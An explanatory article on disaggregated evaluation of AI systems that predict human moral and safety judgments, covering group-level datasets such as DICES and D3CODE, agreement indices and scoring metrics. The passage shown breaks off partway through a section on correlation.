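# Disaggregated evaluation of AI moral-judgment predictors: testing whether they fit some groups better than others

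## What it means to test a moral-judgment predictor group by group

Disaggregated evaluation means scoring an AI system separately for each group of people it concerns, instead of reporting one figure for everybody. Researchers have used it on face analysis, speech recognition and medical risk scores, and have often found groups for which a system performed poorly despite a good average. It also works on AI systems that predict moral judgments, such as whether people will find an action acceptable or a chatbot's reply unsafe. Such a system can predict most people's judgments closely and still be badly wrong about other people's.

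### Predictors and how researchers usually test them

A *predictor* is any system that outputs the moral or opinion judgment it expects from people. An *item* is the case being judged, which may be an action, a conversation, a dilemma or a survey question. A *rater* (many papers say "annotator") is a person whose judgment of an item has been recorded.

The easiest predictor to build is a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. The prompt's wording matters because asking a model whether an act is right can produce a different answer from asking it what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found this difference using a whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to report a person who has committed a crime. The study compared what models called morally right, what they expected people to do, and what they chose themselves.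 It had no human answers for these scenarios, so it doesn't show which of the three is closest to real people.

Instead of prompting a model, a developer can train it on moral labels. Delphi, a well-known example, learned from 1.75 million judgments, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. A predictor can also receive a description of the person whose judgment it should give. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave models a survey about workplace scenarios and prompted them to answer as an ordinary member of the public from Germany, with an age and gender that changed from one respondent to the next. In some predictors, a language model infers short written principles from recorded judgments and then applies these *extracted principles*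 to new cases.

Moral-judgment predictors are usually tested in much the same way. The tester sets aside some judgments that are not used to build the predictor (the *held-out judgments*), runs the predictor on the same items, and reports how well its output matches those judgments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the model's verdicts with some reference standard. The result is often a single number. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of human participants in 2023 and found a correlation of .95.

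A correlation only shows that two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model can exaggerate every judgment and still correlate very highly with human ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an example from Matthew Grizzard's study. The predictions of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, correlated highly with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations, but they clearly differed from the human average in 52 of those situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions better than people did, and bad actions worse. Both models date from before 2025, so the figures don't describe current models, but a high correlation could hide the same exaggeration in a newer one.

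### What one number hides

Averaging over people hides something else. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that 100 raters judge the same items, 90 of them from group A and 10 from group B. The predictor matches 85% of group A's judgments and 55% of group B's. Its overall accuracy is then

0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 76.5% + 5.5% = 82%.

The predictor does barely better than chance on yes-or-no judgments for group B, but anyone who sees only the 82% will think it does decently for everyone. The difference in accuracy between the groups, here 30 points, is the *gap*. A wider gap would barely change the overall figure. If group B's accuracy dropped to 25%, well below guessing, overall accuracy would still be 79%. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe the extreme case of a system that is right on all 90 data points from one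 group and wrong on all 10 from the other, which makes it 90% accurate overall.

The overall figure also depends on how many raters the tester recruits from each group. With 50 from each, the same invented predictor would score 70%.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between groups before a predictor is scored. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing evaluations for focusing on majority opinion. Such a test reduces the judgments on each item to one verdict, then scores the predictor against it. If everyone in group A calls an act acceptable, everyone in group B calls it wrong, and group A is larger, the majority verdict is "acceptable", and a predictor that outputs "acceptable" is scored as correct. Breaking the scores down by group afterward can't recover group B's disagreement, because the verdict leaves it out. A group-by-group test therefore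 needs the individual judgments, each with the relevant traits of the rater who gave it.

### Where the method comes from

The best-known disaggregated evaluation comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that label a face as female or male, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, but they were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Breaking the results down by only one trait at a time would have hidden the highest error rates. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

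Medicine began reporting results by group before machine learning did. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) cite a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule that required clinical trial results to be broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. They recommended that every released machine-learning model come with a model card, a short document that reports its performance for single groups and for intersections such as age and race together. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness failures in generative models, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would make this breakdown compulsory.

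Barocas and colleagues discussed the decisions involved in such an evaluation, using face analysis as their running example. The right-hand column of the table gives a counterpart for moral judgments. There, a *demographic group* shares a background trait such as age or country, and a *value subgroup* shares a measured outlook such as an ideology.

| Design choice | Options in Barocas and colleagues | Counterpart for a moral-judgment predictor |
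|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that a gap exists, or look for its cause; explore, or confirm a hypothesis | Does a safety classifier fit older raters worse, and if so why? |
| Who runs it | Developers, outsiders, or both | Outsiders can test any model they can prompt, usually without seeing its training data |
| When | Before or after deployment | Before predictions start to stand in for people's answers |
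| What | The whole system or one component | Extracted principles, or the principles plus the model that applies them |
| Where | In the laboratory or in actual use | A fixed list of items, or the cases that users bring |
| Which groups | Social categories or observable properties; single or intersecting traits | Demographic groups or value subgroups |
| Other factors | Mirror the real population, hold the factors constant, or vary them | Same items and instructions for every group |
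| Dataset | Reuse, scrape, take from actual use, or collect afresh | Old ratings that include rater traits, or a new panel |
| Metric | One or several; absolute or relative gaps | Share of matching verdicts, or distance between spreads of opinion |
| Analysis | Bare scores, or scores with their uncertainty | Uncertainty that allows for many judgments from one rater |
| Transparency | How much to publish | Published ratings can expose raters' views |

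How much a result can prove depends on whether the evaluation is confirmatory or exploratory. In a confirmatory evaluation, researchers state a hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that could affect performance. An exploratory evaluation doesn't meet these conditions, so it can only suggest where to look. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory, because the other factors make confirmatory ones so hard to design. They cite a US government test in which face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The cause may have been that the time between photographs differed between groups. Something similar can happen with a panel of raters. If older raters get more of the contentious items, the predictor will appear to fit them worse, even if it fits all ages equally well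 on the same items.

### No shared answer key

*Gender Shades* groups the people shown in photographs. Each photograph belongs to one group and has one label, so a system could in principle label every photograph correctly. With moral judgments, the groups are instead made up of raters, who all judge the same items and may give the same item opposite labels.

Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed "ground truth" labels, meaning labels that count as the correct answer. That assumption mostly fails for moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people disagree, and that accuracy against one reference standard is then the wrong measure. They prefer to assess whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent. Disaggregated evaluation still compares the model with people, but it uses each group's own judgments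 as the standard for that group instead of applying a single standard to everyone.

These standards can conflict, and then one answer cannot satisfy both groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, supply the mathematics, with healthcare as a main application. For any input, the best estimate available to a predictor that doesn't know the group is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how likely each group is given that input. When every rater judges every item, the item gives no clue to the rater's group, so the weights are simply the groups' shares of the panel. Return to the invented panel of 90 and 10, and say that 20% of group A and 80% of group B call some act wrong. The best group-blind estimate is

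0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 26%,

which is 6 points away from group A and 54 points away from group B. More data would not help, and neither would a cleverer model, since 26% is the correct answer to a question about the panel as a whole.

Russo and colleagues tested how well models predict moral disagreement, using 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 individual judgments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that did. The GPT models, the newest of which was o3-mini from early 2025, were off by 0.25 on average and by about 0.34 where commenters split almost evenly. On those dilemmas, a model's answers often converged on one verdict, usually "acceptable". This doesn't prove that the models fit some groups better than others, since an even split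 can arise within every group as well as between groups. But the models' errors were largest on the dilemmas where such a difference in fit has the most room to appear.

### Default fit and steered fit

A predictor's *default fit* to a group is how well it matches the group's judgments when the prompt doesn't specify whose judgment to give. Its *steered fit* is how well it matches them when the prompt names the group or the person's traits. Pfohl and colleagues make the same distinction between "subgroup-agnostic" and "subgroup-aware" models. In the invented case above, a subgroup-aware predictor could correctly answer 20% for group A and 80% for group B.

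Whether default fit or steered fit matters depends on how the model is used. People who ask a chatbot for moral advice rarely start by stating their age and politics, so default fit is the relevant measure for them. A researcher who has a model simulate the members of a survey panel relies on steered fit.

A model's default moral judgments can't be assumed to match the average person's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most major providers a survey based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns under headings such as care, loyalty and authority. Their answers differed from those of a nationally representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Kirgis asked for the models' own answers rather than predictions of other people's, but the result is still evidence against expecting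 models' default answers to match people's more closely simply because the models become more capable.

In theory, steering should help. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, knowledge of the group generally improved predictions when group membership carried information that the other inputs lacked. On US census data, it improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every racial and ethnic group, but helped less with predictions of income. However, those models had learned from labeled examples of each group, while a language model told to answer as a 70-year-old woman has only its general training to draw on.

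The results for language models are less encouraging. Russo and colleagues gave the model a different age and gender with each query, in proportions that mirrored the forum's users, and it matched the forum slightly less well than the standard GPT models did. They scored the match to the whole forum, not to each age or gender group, so the evidence on steered fit is indirect. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) tested steering more directly. It compared models' answers to a moral-foundations questionnaire with Norwegian answers, before and after a prompt that described a Nordic respondent. After the prompt, a gap remained in all three models that had passed the study's attention check. Only 13 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested steerability of any kind, so most of what researchers know concerns default fit.

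### Matching people and being right

All these tests measure descriptive accuracy, which is how closely a predictor's outputs match the judgments people make, not whether those judgments are morally right. If nearly everyone in a group approves of some cruel punishment, the most accurate predictor for that group will predict approval, but its high score doesn't show that the punishment is right.

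Barocas and colleagues warn that a disaggregated evaluation's results are meaningless when discrimination has made the labels inaccurate and nobody can identify how. The warning applies less to a purely descriptive test, where the predictor only aims to match what raters judge. A prejudiced judgment is still an accurate label for that purpose, so the errors to worry about are careless answers and misread questions. The warning applies fully once someone uses the predictions to decide how a system should behave, because they are then treating a group's approval of an action as a reason to do it.

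## Choosing the judgments and the groups

Most collections of human judgments have too few raters per item for a group-by-group test. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, put the usual number at three to five, so a group that makes up a fifth of the raters will often have one member or none judging an item. Many datasets also don't record who the raters were, as Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *D3CODE*.

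A usable dataset needs individual labels, rater traits, and an identifier that links all of one person's labels. It also needs several raters from every group on the same items. When nobody can rate everything, the next best option is to assign items at random within each group.

### The design of DICES

A team mostly at Google Research built DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) for comparisons of this kind. Its conversations come from a pool of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Each has at most five turns. Because people were trying to provoke the chatbot, a gap between groups on DICES may not appear in ordinary chats.

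The dataset has two parts. For the 990-item set, 173 people in India and the United States each rated some of the conversations, giving every conversation 60 to 70 ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first round of ratings left some conversations with many more raters from one country than from the other, so a mostly new pool rated all 990 again with equal numbers from each country. For the 350-item set, 123 people in the United States rated every conversation. This set is better for comparing groups because every group judged the same items.

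Raters of the 350-item set answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". If they answered "unsure" to at least one and "yes" to none, it was "unsure". Otherwise it was "safe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

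This rule makes some raters look more alike than they are. If one person calls a reply biased and another calls it false, the dataset's overall rating records both judgments as "unsafe", so the two raters appear to agree.

Papers that use the 350-item set report 123, 112 or 104 raters, because they treat unreliable raters differently. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people and kept 104, after removing 19 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, removed only the 11 whose labels differed from the majority's more than 80% of the time, which left 112. They also counted "unsure" as "safe", so their labels differ slightly from the originals.

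These exclusions can change the makeup of the groups. Subtracting the published counts (a calculation the DICES paper doesn't make) shows that the 19 removed raters were 14 men and 5 women, and that they included 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Excluding raters for disagreeing with the majority is especially risky, because a minority with its own view of safety will also disagree. The 80% threshold is so extreme that it probably caught mostly careless raters, and several of the 11 had labeled nearly everything the same way. A lower threshold could remove the people the test is meant to find. Rating speed and identical answers throughout are safer signs of carelessness, and a tester can run the analysis with and without the suspect raters.

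### How far a safety rating is a moral judgment

Some DICES questions are plainly moral, such as whether a reply incites hatred against a group. Others are factual, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, or mostly about what a company wants from its product, such as whether a reply promotes a celebrity. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, include legal concerns and health advice under "safety", along with toxicity and harm.

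The sample conversations in Movva and colleagues show the mixture. In one, the chatbot shrugs off a question about siblings marrying, and 78% of raters called its reply unsafe. Most of them could have had a moral reason, since 61% of all raters marked the reply as harmful, but 28% marked it as misinformation. In another, the chatbot recommends tea for a cough, and 63% called that unsafe. They were probably judging that chatbots shouldn't give health advice, since it's hard to believe that so many people think recommending tea is wrong.

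Experts also apply the word "safe" differently. Google's trust-and-safety specialists disagreed with the majority of the DICES raters on 34% of the 350 conversations, nearly always by rating "unsafe" what the majority rated "safe". Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, call safety labels generally confusing and add that there is no clear ground truth for what a model *should* do.

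Some raters may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a model to each DICES rater's labels and found that raters judged the whole conversation, although the instructions told them to judge only the last reply. A harmless reply to a racist message could then count as unsafe because of what the user wrote. If one group made this mistake more often than another, a predictor that followed the instructions would fit that group worse, and the gap would not be due to a difference in moral outlook.

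The answers on harm and bias are therefore better than the overall verdict for testing moral predictions. DICES stores these answers separately, so anyone using the dataset can choose them afterward.

### Raters from more than one country

The 350-item set covers only the United States, and the 990-item set adds only India. Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries for D3CODE, with at least 500 from each of eight world regions. Each person rated how offensive they found 40 of the dataset's 4,554 English-language social-media comments, on a five-point scale. The raters then filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements measure concern for care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), authority, loyalty and purity. A tester can therefore group the same raters by region or by moral outlook.

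This dataset has far fewer ratings per item than DICES. Each comment has at least three raters per region, and with three raters the share who find it offensive can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a tester has to pool many comments before saying anything about a region. The dataset also probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments, because half of its comments came from a range where earlier raters had disagreed about how toxic they were, and another 40% mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion.

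All raters also had to report reading and writing English well, so those from Egypt or Brazil are unusual in their own countries. Yet raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, against about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Davani and colleagues dropped those answers from their analysis, and so lost a larger share of labels from some regions than from others. Half of the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language and the other half used their own, so a tester would want to hold this condition constant.

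At the other extreme, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025), in *DIASAFETY-CC*, had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India re-rate 1,095 short dialogues. The original labels marked 501 of the dialogues as unsafe, and the new ones marked 959. This difference may come partly from how the labels were produced rather than from culture. Classifiers had produced many of the original labels, with people checking only a sample, and the new rule counted a three-to-three tie as unsafe.

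Three people also can't represent a country. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) was 0.42 among the three Indian volunteers but only 0.19 among the three Nigerians, lower than the 0.32 among all six. The Nigerian volunteers therefore had no shared standard that set them apart from the Indian ones, and a predictor that matched their majority verdict badly might only be missing the quirks of two individuals. The set does include a written reason for every label, which can show whether a rater objected on moral grounds.

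### Checking that a grouping matters

Before scoring a predictor on Nigerians and Indians, or on men and women, it makes sense to check whether members of each group judge alike. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares agreement within a group to agreement between the group and everyone else.

They measure agreement inside the group with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

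If two members of a group disagree on 30% of items, for instance, and chance alone would make them disagree on 45% (both numbers are invented), alpha is 1 − 30/45 = 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. For agreement across groups, they use a similar measure that pairs each member with an outsider. The group's score is then

group association index = agreement inside the group ÷ agreement with outsiders.

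When the index is near 1, we learn little about how people judge from knowing their group. An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. An index below 1 means the opposite, which suggests that the group contains people with quite different views.

Small groups can produce a high or low index by chance. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters without changing their answers, recalculate the index, and repeat both steps many times. If race is unrelated to the answers, the real index should be similar to those from the shuffled data.

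On the 350-item DICES set, with 104 raters, none of the age groups or genders stood out from the shuffled results. Race mattered somewhat, and race combined with gender mattered more:

| Group | Raters | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
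| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White raters look unremarkable as a whole, but the men and women differed. The men agreed with one another fairly well and chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the women agreed little. The nine Asian women barely agreed with one another beyond chance, so a single accuracy figure for them would average over very different opinions.

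The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only the index for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of groups tested, and it is based on nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues call their analysis exploratory.

The index should also be reported with its two components, agreement within the group and agreement with outsiders, because a group can have a high index even when its members agree little. In an earlier release of the D3CODE data, raters over 50 from the "Sinosphere" (China and culturally related countries) had the highest index, 2.2. Their agreement with one another was only 0.137, but that was more than twice their agreement with outsiders, 0.061. Which group agrees most can also depend on the measure of agreement. By alpha, Latine raters agreed most of any race in DICES, but when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many raters gave the most popular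 answer, White raters agreed most. Alpha discounts agreement when a group leans heavily toward one answer, since two raters who nearly always say "safe" will often agree by chance.

A grouping can pass this check without there being a detectable gap in how well a predictor fits the groups, as Movva and colleagues found when they scored GPT-4 on the DICES groups.

### Single traits and intersections

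Groups defined by a single trait are the easiest to defend. They have the most raters and keep the number of comparisons low, and because other datasets usually record the same traits, a result can be checked there. *AltRA-Test* (2026), for example, scores newer models on 13 DICES groups that each share one trait, such as an age band or a level of education.

Grouping raters by a single trait can reveal a sharp division. Homan and colleagues describe a DICES conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

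Intersections of traits are worth testing because results for each trait alone can hide the worst-served group, as *Gender Shades* argued about faces. Homan and colleagues modeled the ratings from both DICES sets together and found strong joint effects of race and gender that neither trait alone would have predicted, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women.

The trouble is that every added trait multiplies the number of cells. Take an invented panel of 120 raters, spread evenly over five races, two genders and three age bands:

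120 ÷ (5 × 2 × 3) = 4 raters per cell.

Real panels are not spread evenly across groups. The table shows the averages for the invented panel beside the smallest cells among the 104 raters in DICES.

| Split | Cells | Average cell, 120 raters | Smallest cell in DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Race and gender | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Race and age | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Race, gender and age | 30 | 4 | 1 or 0 |

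The last entry is deduced from a race-and-age cell that holds two people. Splitting that cell by gender must leave at least one cell with one person or none. The figure of two comes from Prabhakaran and colleagues, whose age totals don't match those in the DICES paper (34 members of Generation Z instead of 49, for example), so the exact numbers are uncertain.

When a cell has four raters, one person changing their mind about a conversation moves the cell's share of "unsafe" verdicts for that conversation by 25 percentage points. Adding more conversations doesn't solve this, because a tester who has four people rate 350 conversations learns a great deal about those four but very little about others like them.

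Recruiting enough people for every cell is expensive. Twenty raters in each of the 30 cells means 600 raters. The median time per conversation in DICES was 120 seconds, so rating all 350 conversations would take each rater nearly 12 hours, or about 7,000 hours in total. It's usually better to pick one or two intersections in advance, for a stated reason, and recruit for those. The DICES team did something like this when they aimed for equal numbers in 12 cells of age by race. They set no equal target for gender within those cells, and among the Black raters they kept, there were 16 women and only 7 men.

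### Value subgroups

Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic traits as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. For moral judgments, a more direct measure is often available. To test whether a predictor mispredicts the judgments of religious traditionalists, for example, an evaluator can ask raters about religion and tradition rather than use age or region as proxies. Movva and colleagues likewise suspect that traits beyond race and gender, such as past experience of online harm, may better explain who agrees with a model.

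Demographic groups have advantages too. People recognize them, and complaints about unfair treatment usually concern them. A tester also has less freedom in defining them than in defining value subgroups, which depend on the tester's choice of questions and group boundaries.

Davani and colleagues compared the two kinds of group. They sorted people into six clusters by their scores on the moral questionnaire, using k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups people with similar scores into a chosen number of clusters. The clusters overlapped with geography. Members of the cluster that agreed most with every kind of moral statement came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries.

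They then calculated the GRASP index for both groupings. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster had the highest index, 1.46, but the paper describes its moral profile inconsistently, so it isn't clear what its members share. Region was therefore a more dependable grouping here than moral outlook, even though the raters were judging offensiveness.

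This result doesn't rule out value subgroups in general. The questionnaire measures very broad concerns, and a narrower question, such as one about free speech, might separate these raters better. Two of the clusters may also partly reflect how people use rating scales, since raters in one agreed most with nearly everything and raters in the other agreed least. People who give high ratings on a moral questionnaire may also give high ratings for offensiveness.

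### The circularity problem

Testing a predictor on the same moral judgments used to form the value subgroups is circular and can produce a false gap between them. This problem can arise when a dataset has no questionnaire and researchers instead group raters who answered alike.

Suppose a large number of raters each judge ten acts by flipping a coin between "acceptable" and "wrong". A tester ranks the raters by how often they said "wrong" and calls the top half strict and the bottom half lenient. By luck alone, the strict half will have said "wrong" 62.3% of the time on average and the lenient half 37.7%. A predictor that always outputs "wrong" will therefore fit the strict half better by 24.6 percentage points, even though the answers reflect no moral views. On ten new acts, both halves would say "wrong" half the time on average, and the gap would disappear.

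Real raters do differ, so some of the gap in real data would be genuine, but nobody could say how much. The GRASP check doesn't help, because grouping raters by their answers guarantees that they agree more with one another than with outsiders. Shuffling raters between groups destroys that pattern, so the grouping passes the check easily. The country clusters in the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about self-driving car crashes, raise the same problem because they were formed from answers to the survey's own dilemmas.

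The remedy is to form the subgroups from answers to separate questions, as D3CODE does with its moral questionnaire. These questions must also differ in content from the items. A tester who asks about abortion in both has asked the same thing twice. The D3CODE raters answered the moral questions right after reading dozens of comments, many of them offensive, which may have influenced their answers. Asking the questions on another day would reduce that risk.

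When a dataset has only the judgments, a tester can use half of the items to form the groups and the other half to score the predictor. This removes the gap that comes from chance. But the groups are still defined by how strictly people judge, so the answers of any predictor that treats everyone the same will tend to be closer to one group's judgments. A gap between groups formed on separate questions is more informative, because the way the groups were formed doesn't guarantee it.

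## Choosing how to score each group

Before calculating a gap between groups, a tester has to decide whether the predictor should match each member's own label, the group's majority label, or the full spread of the group's answers. If 60% of a group call an act wrong and the predictor outputs "wrong", it matches the majority label but mispredicts the other 40% of members, and its output doesn't show that the group is divided.

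The right target depends on how people will use the predictions. A researcher who has a model fill in a survey for a thousand simulated people needs the individual labels to be right. A company that wants one rule for a whole region may only care about the majority there, and somebody who wants to know how controversial an act is needs the spread of answers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 papers and found that models have gradually moved from predicting a consensus to predicting individual raters, then groups, and recently the whole spread of answers. Tests have changed too. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which entrants predicted the share of raters who chose each label in one task and the label that a particular rater chose in the other.

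### One predictor, two groups

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two groups answer ten yes-or-no questions about whether an act is wrong. Group A splits 9 to 1 on every question and group B splits 6 to 4. The predictor gives one verdict per question and matches group A's majority on eight questions and group B's on nine.

Majority accuracy is the share of items on which the predictor's verdict matches the group's majority. It is 80% for group A and 90% for group B, so the predictor appears to serve group A worse.

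Individual accuracy is the share of all the group's labels that match the predictor's verdicts. When the predictor agrees with group A's majority on an item, it matches 90% of the group's labels on that item; otherwise it matches 10%. For group B, the figures are 60% and 40%.

Group A: (8 × 90% + 2 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 74%

Group B: (9 × 60% + 1 × 40%) ÷ 10 = 58%

Now group B looks worse served, by 16 points.

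A tester can score the spread by treating a predictor's "yes" as a prediction that 100% of the group will say yes, then measuring how far that is from the share who actually do.

Group A: (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.26

Group B: (9 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.42

Group B scores worse again, but this isn't additional evidence, because the distances are the shares of labels that the predictor missed, 1 − 0.74 and 1 − 0.58. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by one of the competition's entrants, notes the same equivalence between error rate and absolute distance on yes-or-no data.

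Group B's 58% is also close to the highest score the predictor could get for that group. The predictor must give every member of a group the same answer, so even if it got every majority right, it would match only 90% of group A's labels and 60% of group B's. These maximum scores are the groups' *ceilings*. The predictor is 16 points below the ceiling for group A and only 2 points below it for group B.

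| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse served | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 80% | 90% | A | How often does the verdict match what most of the group think? |
| Individual accuracy | 74% | 58% | B | How often does it match what a given member thinks? |
| Points below the ceiling | 16 | 2 | A | How much could a better verdict for the whole group gain? |
| Mean distance from the group's share | 0.26 | 0.42 | B | How far is it from the group's real division of opinion? |

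Which of these answers is right depends on what the score is for. A developer deciding where to improve the predictor has more to gain from working on group A, because there's almost nothing to gain for group B while every member gets the same verdict. But if the predictor's output replaces people's own answers, 42% of the answers attributed to group B will be wrong, and those errors matter to the people in it even though no single verdict could have done much better.

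### Working out a ceiling

For any set of items,

ceiling = the average, over items, of the share of the group that gave the most popular answer.

It is fairer to measure how much of the possible improvement over chance a predictor achieves than to divide its individual accuracy by the ceiling. Coin flips would match half of each group's labels, so the predictor achieves (74 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 60% of the possible improvement for group A and (58 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) = 80% for group B. Dividing by the ceiling would give 74 ÷ 90 = 82% for group A and 58 ÷ 60 = 97% for group B, but coin flips would already score 50 ÷ 60 = 83% for group B by that method.

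Small groups make ceilings look too high. Suppose three raters answer every question by flipping a coin. A quarter of the time all three agree, and otherwise two of them do, so the most popular answer has an average share of

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 66.7% = 75%,

although nobody could really predict more than half of their answers. D3CODE has as few as three raters per region on a comment, so a ceiling worked out this way would mean little there. One remedy is to leave out each rater in turn, predict that rater's label from the majority of the others, and see how often the prediction is right. With few raters this tends to err in the other direction, since a majority of a handful of people is an unreliable guide to the group.

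A predictor that receives more information about each person can exceed a group's ceiling. If the younger members of group B mostly say yes and the older ones mostly say no, a predictor that receives everyone's age can predict different answers for them. Even a perfect model of a person would make mistakes, however, because people contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. For a rough calculation, suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions and gives their usual answer with the same probability p every time. Two answers to one question then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is about 85%, so a perfect model of that rater would be right only about 85% of the time.

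### Accuracy when one answer is rare

Accuracy can be high for a group just because its members give the same answer to nearly every item. If a group calls 90 of 100 replies safe, a predictor that always outputs "safe" scores 90%. White men in DICES leaned heavily toward "safe", so a predictor that rarely outputs "unsafe" would fit them better than it fits a stricter group.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving both answers equal weight:

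balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of the "unsafe" labels matched + share of the "safe" labels matched).

The predictor that always outputs "safe" gets a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as a coin flip. Balanced accuracy ignores how common each answer is, so it doesn't show how many labels the predictor gets wrong.

F1 concentrates on one answer, usually the rarer or more serious one. It combines precision, the share of the predictor's "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, with recall, the share of the "unsafe" labels that it found:

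F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 takes no account of the safe replies that a predictor correctly calls safe. It also depends heavily on how often a group objects, which makes it awkward for comparing groups. Take an invented predictor that flags 80% of what any group finds unsafe and 20% of what it finds safe, and score it on 100 replies for two groups:

| | Strict group: 50 unsafe | Lenient group: 10 unsafe |
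|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Missed | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The predictor has the same error rates for both groups, yet their F1 scores are far apart. The gap matters to the lenient group, who would disagree with more than two thirds of the warnings. But it exists because they rarely object, and a tester who reports it without each group's rate of "unsafe" labels lets readers assume that the predictor understands one group better.

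### Ratings on a scale

Many studies ask people how wrong an act is and compare the predictor's ratings with the group's mean rating for each item. The usual measure is the correlation,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

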